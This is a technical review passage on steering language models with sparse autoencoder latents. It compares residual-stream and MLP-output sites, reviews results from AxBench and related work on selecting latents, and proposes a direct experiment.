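Clamping the residual-stream latent can remove more of a concept than clamping the MLP-output latent, but it may not remove everything, because later layers can reconstruct the concept from other information in the stream.

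*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that setting latents to zero was ineffective at suppressing hazardous biological knowledge in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing it required negative values. With c = −20, a token at strength 10 gets a push of −30 along d, which goes well past removing the concept. Intervening on 10 to 20 latents this way removed a significant share of the knowledge, but the side effects were as large as those of an existing unlearning method, or larger.

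### Switching off latents at different sites

Laptev and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing this arithmetic. They started with active latents in a residual-stream SAE of Gemma 2 2B and matched decoder directions to find each one's likely sources, which could be latents in the previous layer's residual stream, the same layer's MLP output, or its attention output. They then subtracted a source's contribution at its own site, reran the model, and checked whether the original latent was still active at the end of the layer. They tested about 13,000 active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18.

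The sources in the previous residual stream had the most influence. Removing a source weakened a latent more when it was the latent's only active source than when it was one of several. In most cases, the team had to remove every source to switch the latent off. One would expect this if the stream adds up contributions, as in the example with 7 and 3.

The comparison somewhat favours the stream, because the previous layer's stream is also the input to this layer's attention and MLP. When a latent had sources in both the stream and the MLP output, removing the stream source often switched off the MLP source too. In the table above, the MLP's contribution of 3 stays fixed because the edit comes after the MLP has run. An edit one block earlier can change it too. The experiment also measured whether a latent stayed active, not what the model wrote.

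Laptev and colleagues also tried to steer text away from advanced physics. They picked ten residual-stream latents between layers 3 and 24, traced related latents through the rest of the model, and reduced these latents while the model continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated the results for coherence and for how much they were about advanced physics. Reducing latents at every layer up to a given one worked better than reducing those at a single layer, and both worked better than reducing only the original ten.

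Many small changes may disturb the activations less than one large one. Steering at many layers to promote a theme usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent.

The traced graphs mix residual-stream latents with latents from the MLP and attention outputs, and the scores aren't split by site. The scores therefore show that spreading an intervention over layers can help, but not how much the MLP-output latents contributed. The suppression test also used only one prompt. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which presents a later method for steering at several layers, describes its SAEs as reconstructing the residual stream.

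### One latent against a steering vector

Conmy and Nanda compared SAE latents with steering vectors from earlier work, which are differences between a model's activations on two prompts. Their SAEs had 131,072 latents, most of them dead, and an L0 of about 60. They judged each vector by the share of completions containing words from a target list, and by how much adding the vector raised the model's loss on ordinary text. A good vector changes that share a lot while raising the loss very little.

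The existing anger vector was the difference between the activations on "Anger" and "Calm" in the residual stream entering layer 20. The most active latent on the second half of "Anger" clearly responded to anger and made up 16% of the total activation. Adding only this latent's direction gave more angry completions than adding the full vector, for the same damage to the model.

The original wedding vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Most of the active latents were interpretable, but a vector built from hand-picked latents steered much worse than the original. The difference between the SAE's reconstructions of the two prompts worked better, but still steered worse than the original at medium strengths. Adding a few latents that were active only on the negative prompt drastically improved the hand-built vectors,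 and Conmy and Nanda were not sure why.

The best wedding vector came from using the SAE only to remove unwanted directions from the original vector. Two latents responded to the spaces that padded the prompts to equal length, and removing their directions improved the steering.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) investigates why decomposing steering vectors directly with an SAE can mislead. One difficulty is that the difference between two activations can contain a negative amount of a latent's direction, but an SAE code can't be negative. The same problem would arise with an SAE on MLP outputs.

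### Difference of means and other baselines

A difference-of-means vector needs no SAE. One averages the activations over texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the result. Averages are linear, so the vector in the residual stream is a sum:

    Δ(r_after) = Δ(r_before) + Δ(a) + Δ(m)

Δ is the difference between the two averages at each site. The residual-stream vector contains everything that earlier layers wrote about the concept, while the MLP-output vector contains only what this layer's MLP adds. An SAE must learn the full direction from data, but this method computes it directly from the averages.

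*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with this and other baselines on the residual streams of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model scored each steered reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0.

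Averaged over four layers, two in each model, prompting scored 0.894, difference of means scored 0.239, and adding SAE directions scored 0.165. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction from labelled examples and scored 0.543. The SAE's low score may be partly due to its labels, since automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract properties.

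Clamping scored only 0.088, about half as much as addition, even though for a rare latent the two interventions add the same vector on almost every token. The printed formula may explain the gap. It subtracts the latent's linear score, taken before the bias and threshold are applied, which can be far from zero even where the latent is off. If the code does the same, the steering strength would vary on every token in a way it wouldn't under true clamping. This could also explain why Wu and colleagues found that small clamping values had much the same effect as large ones. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that clamping itself works badly.

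### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly in *AxBench* because a label describes which text activates a latent, while steering depends on what the latent does to the output. They test this with an output score. They list the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most when multiplied by the model's output weights. Then they strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much the best-placed of those tokens gains in probability and rank.

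For 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, output scores were near zero in the first half of each model and high in the last third. A latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that activated on the word "primary" had an output score near zero, and steering with it either did nothing or produced "school school school". Steering with a latent at layer 22 that had a high output score made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

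Arad and colleagues then reran the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents above a minimum output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
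| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection helped at both layers, but less than a comparison of the first and third rows suggests. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came from rerunning the test. Arad and colleagues suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could be the cause. They didn't rerun the baselines, which might also have scored higher on a rerun. The selected scores also leave out the concepts whose latents failed the test, while the baselines cover all 500. These results suggest that choosing latents by their effect helps a lot, and that SAE steering may roughly match or beat difference of means but remains well behind prompting.

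*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the choice of latent matters, since picking the latents whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs with 16K latents on the middle-layer residual streams of three models, using five architectures and six sparsity levels, and ranked the SAEs by interpretability and by steering score. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

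The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and disappeared in the densest ones. Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores were on average 52.5% higher than with selection by output score, but tau fell to about zero.

The Llama SAEs' interpretability scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 between the residual stream and the MLP output. Because interpretability is only weakly linked to steering, a gap this small is almost no evidence of which site's latents would steer better.

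### An untested preference

No published experiment appears to have steered with both MLP-output and residual-stream latents on the same task. Wu et al., Arad et al. and Wang et al. all used residual-stream SAEs, and Arad et al. list the lack of MLP and attention latents as a limitation. The preference for the residual stream therefore rests on convention and on two arguments, that clamping there acts on the whole of a concept and that its dictionary is more likely to contain whole features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, follows the convention by describing SAE steering as adding or suppressing a latent's direction in the residual stream.

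A direct test would take fairly little work, because Gemma Scope already has SAEs for both sites. The concepts should come from a list that doesn't depend on either dictionary, since *AxBench* drew its concepts from residual-stream latents. For each concept, the test would use the latent from each dictionary with the largest effect on the output, with SAEs of the same width and similar L0 after the same block. Addition should use the same range of vector lengths for both, so that any difference in the text comes from the directions. Clamping would need a separate test on removing a concept, preferably at a layer where the MLP writes only part of that concept.
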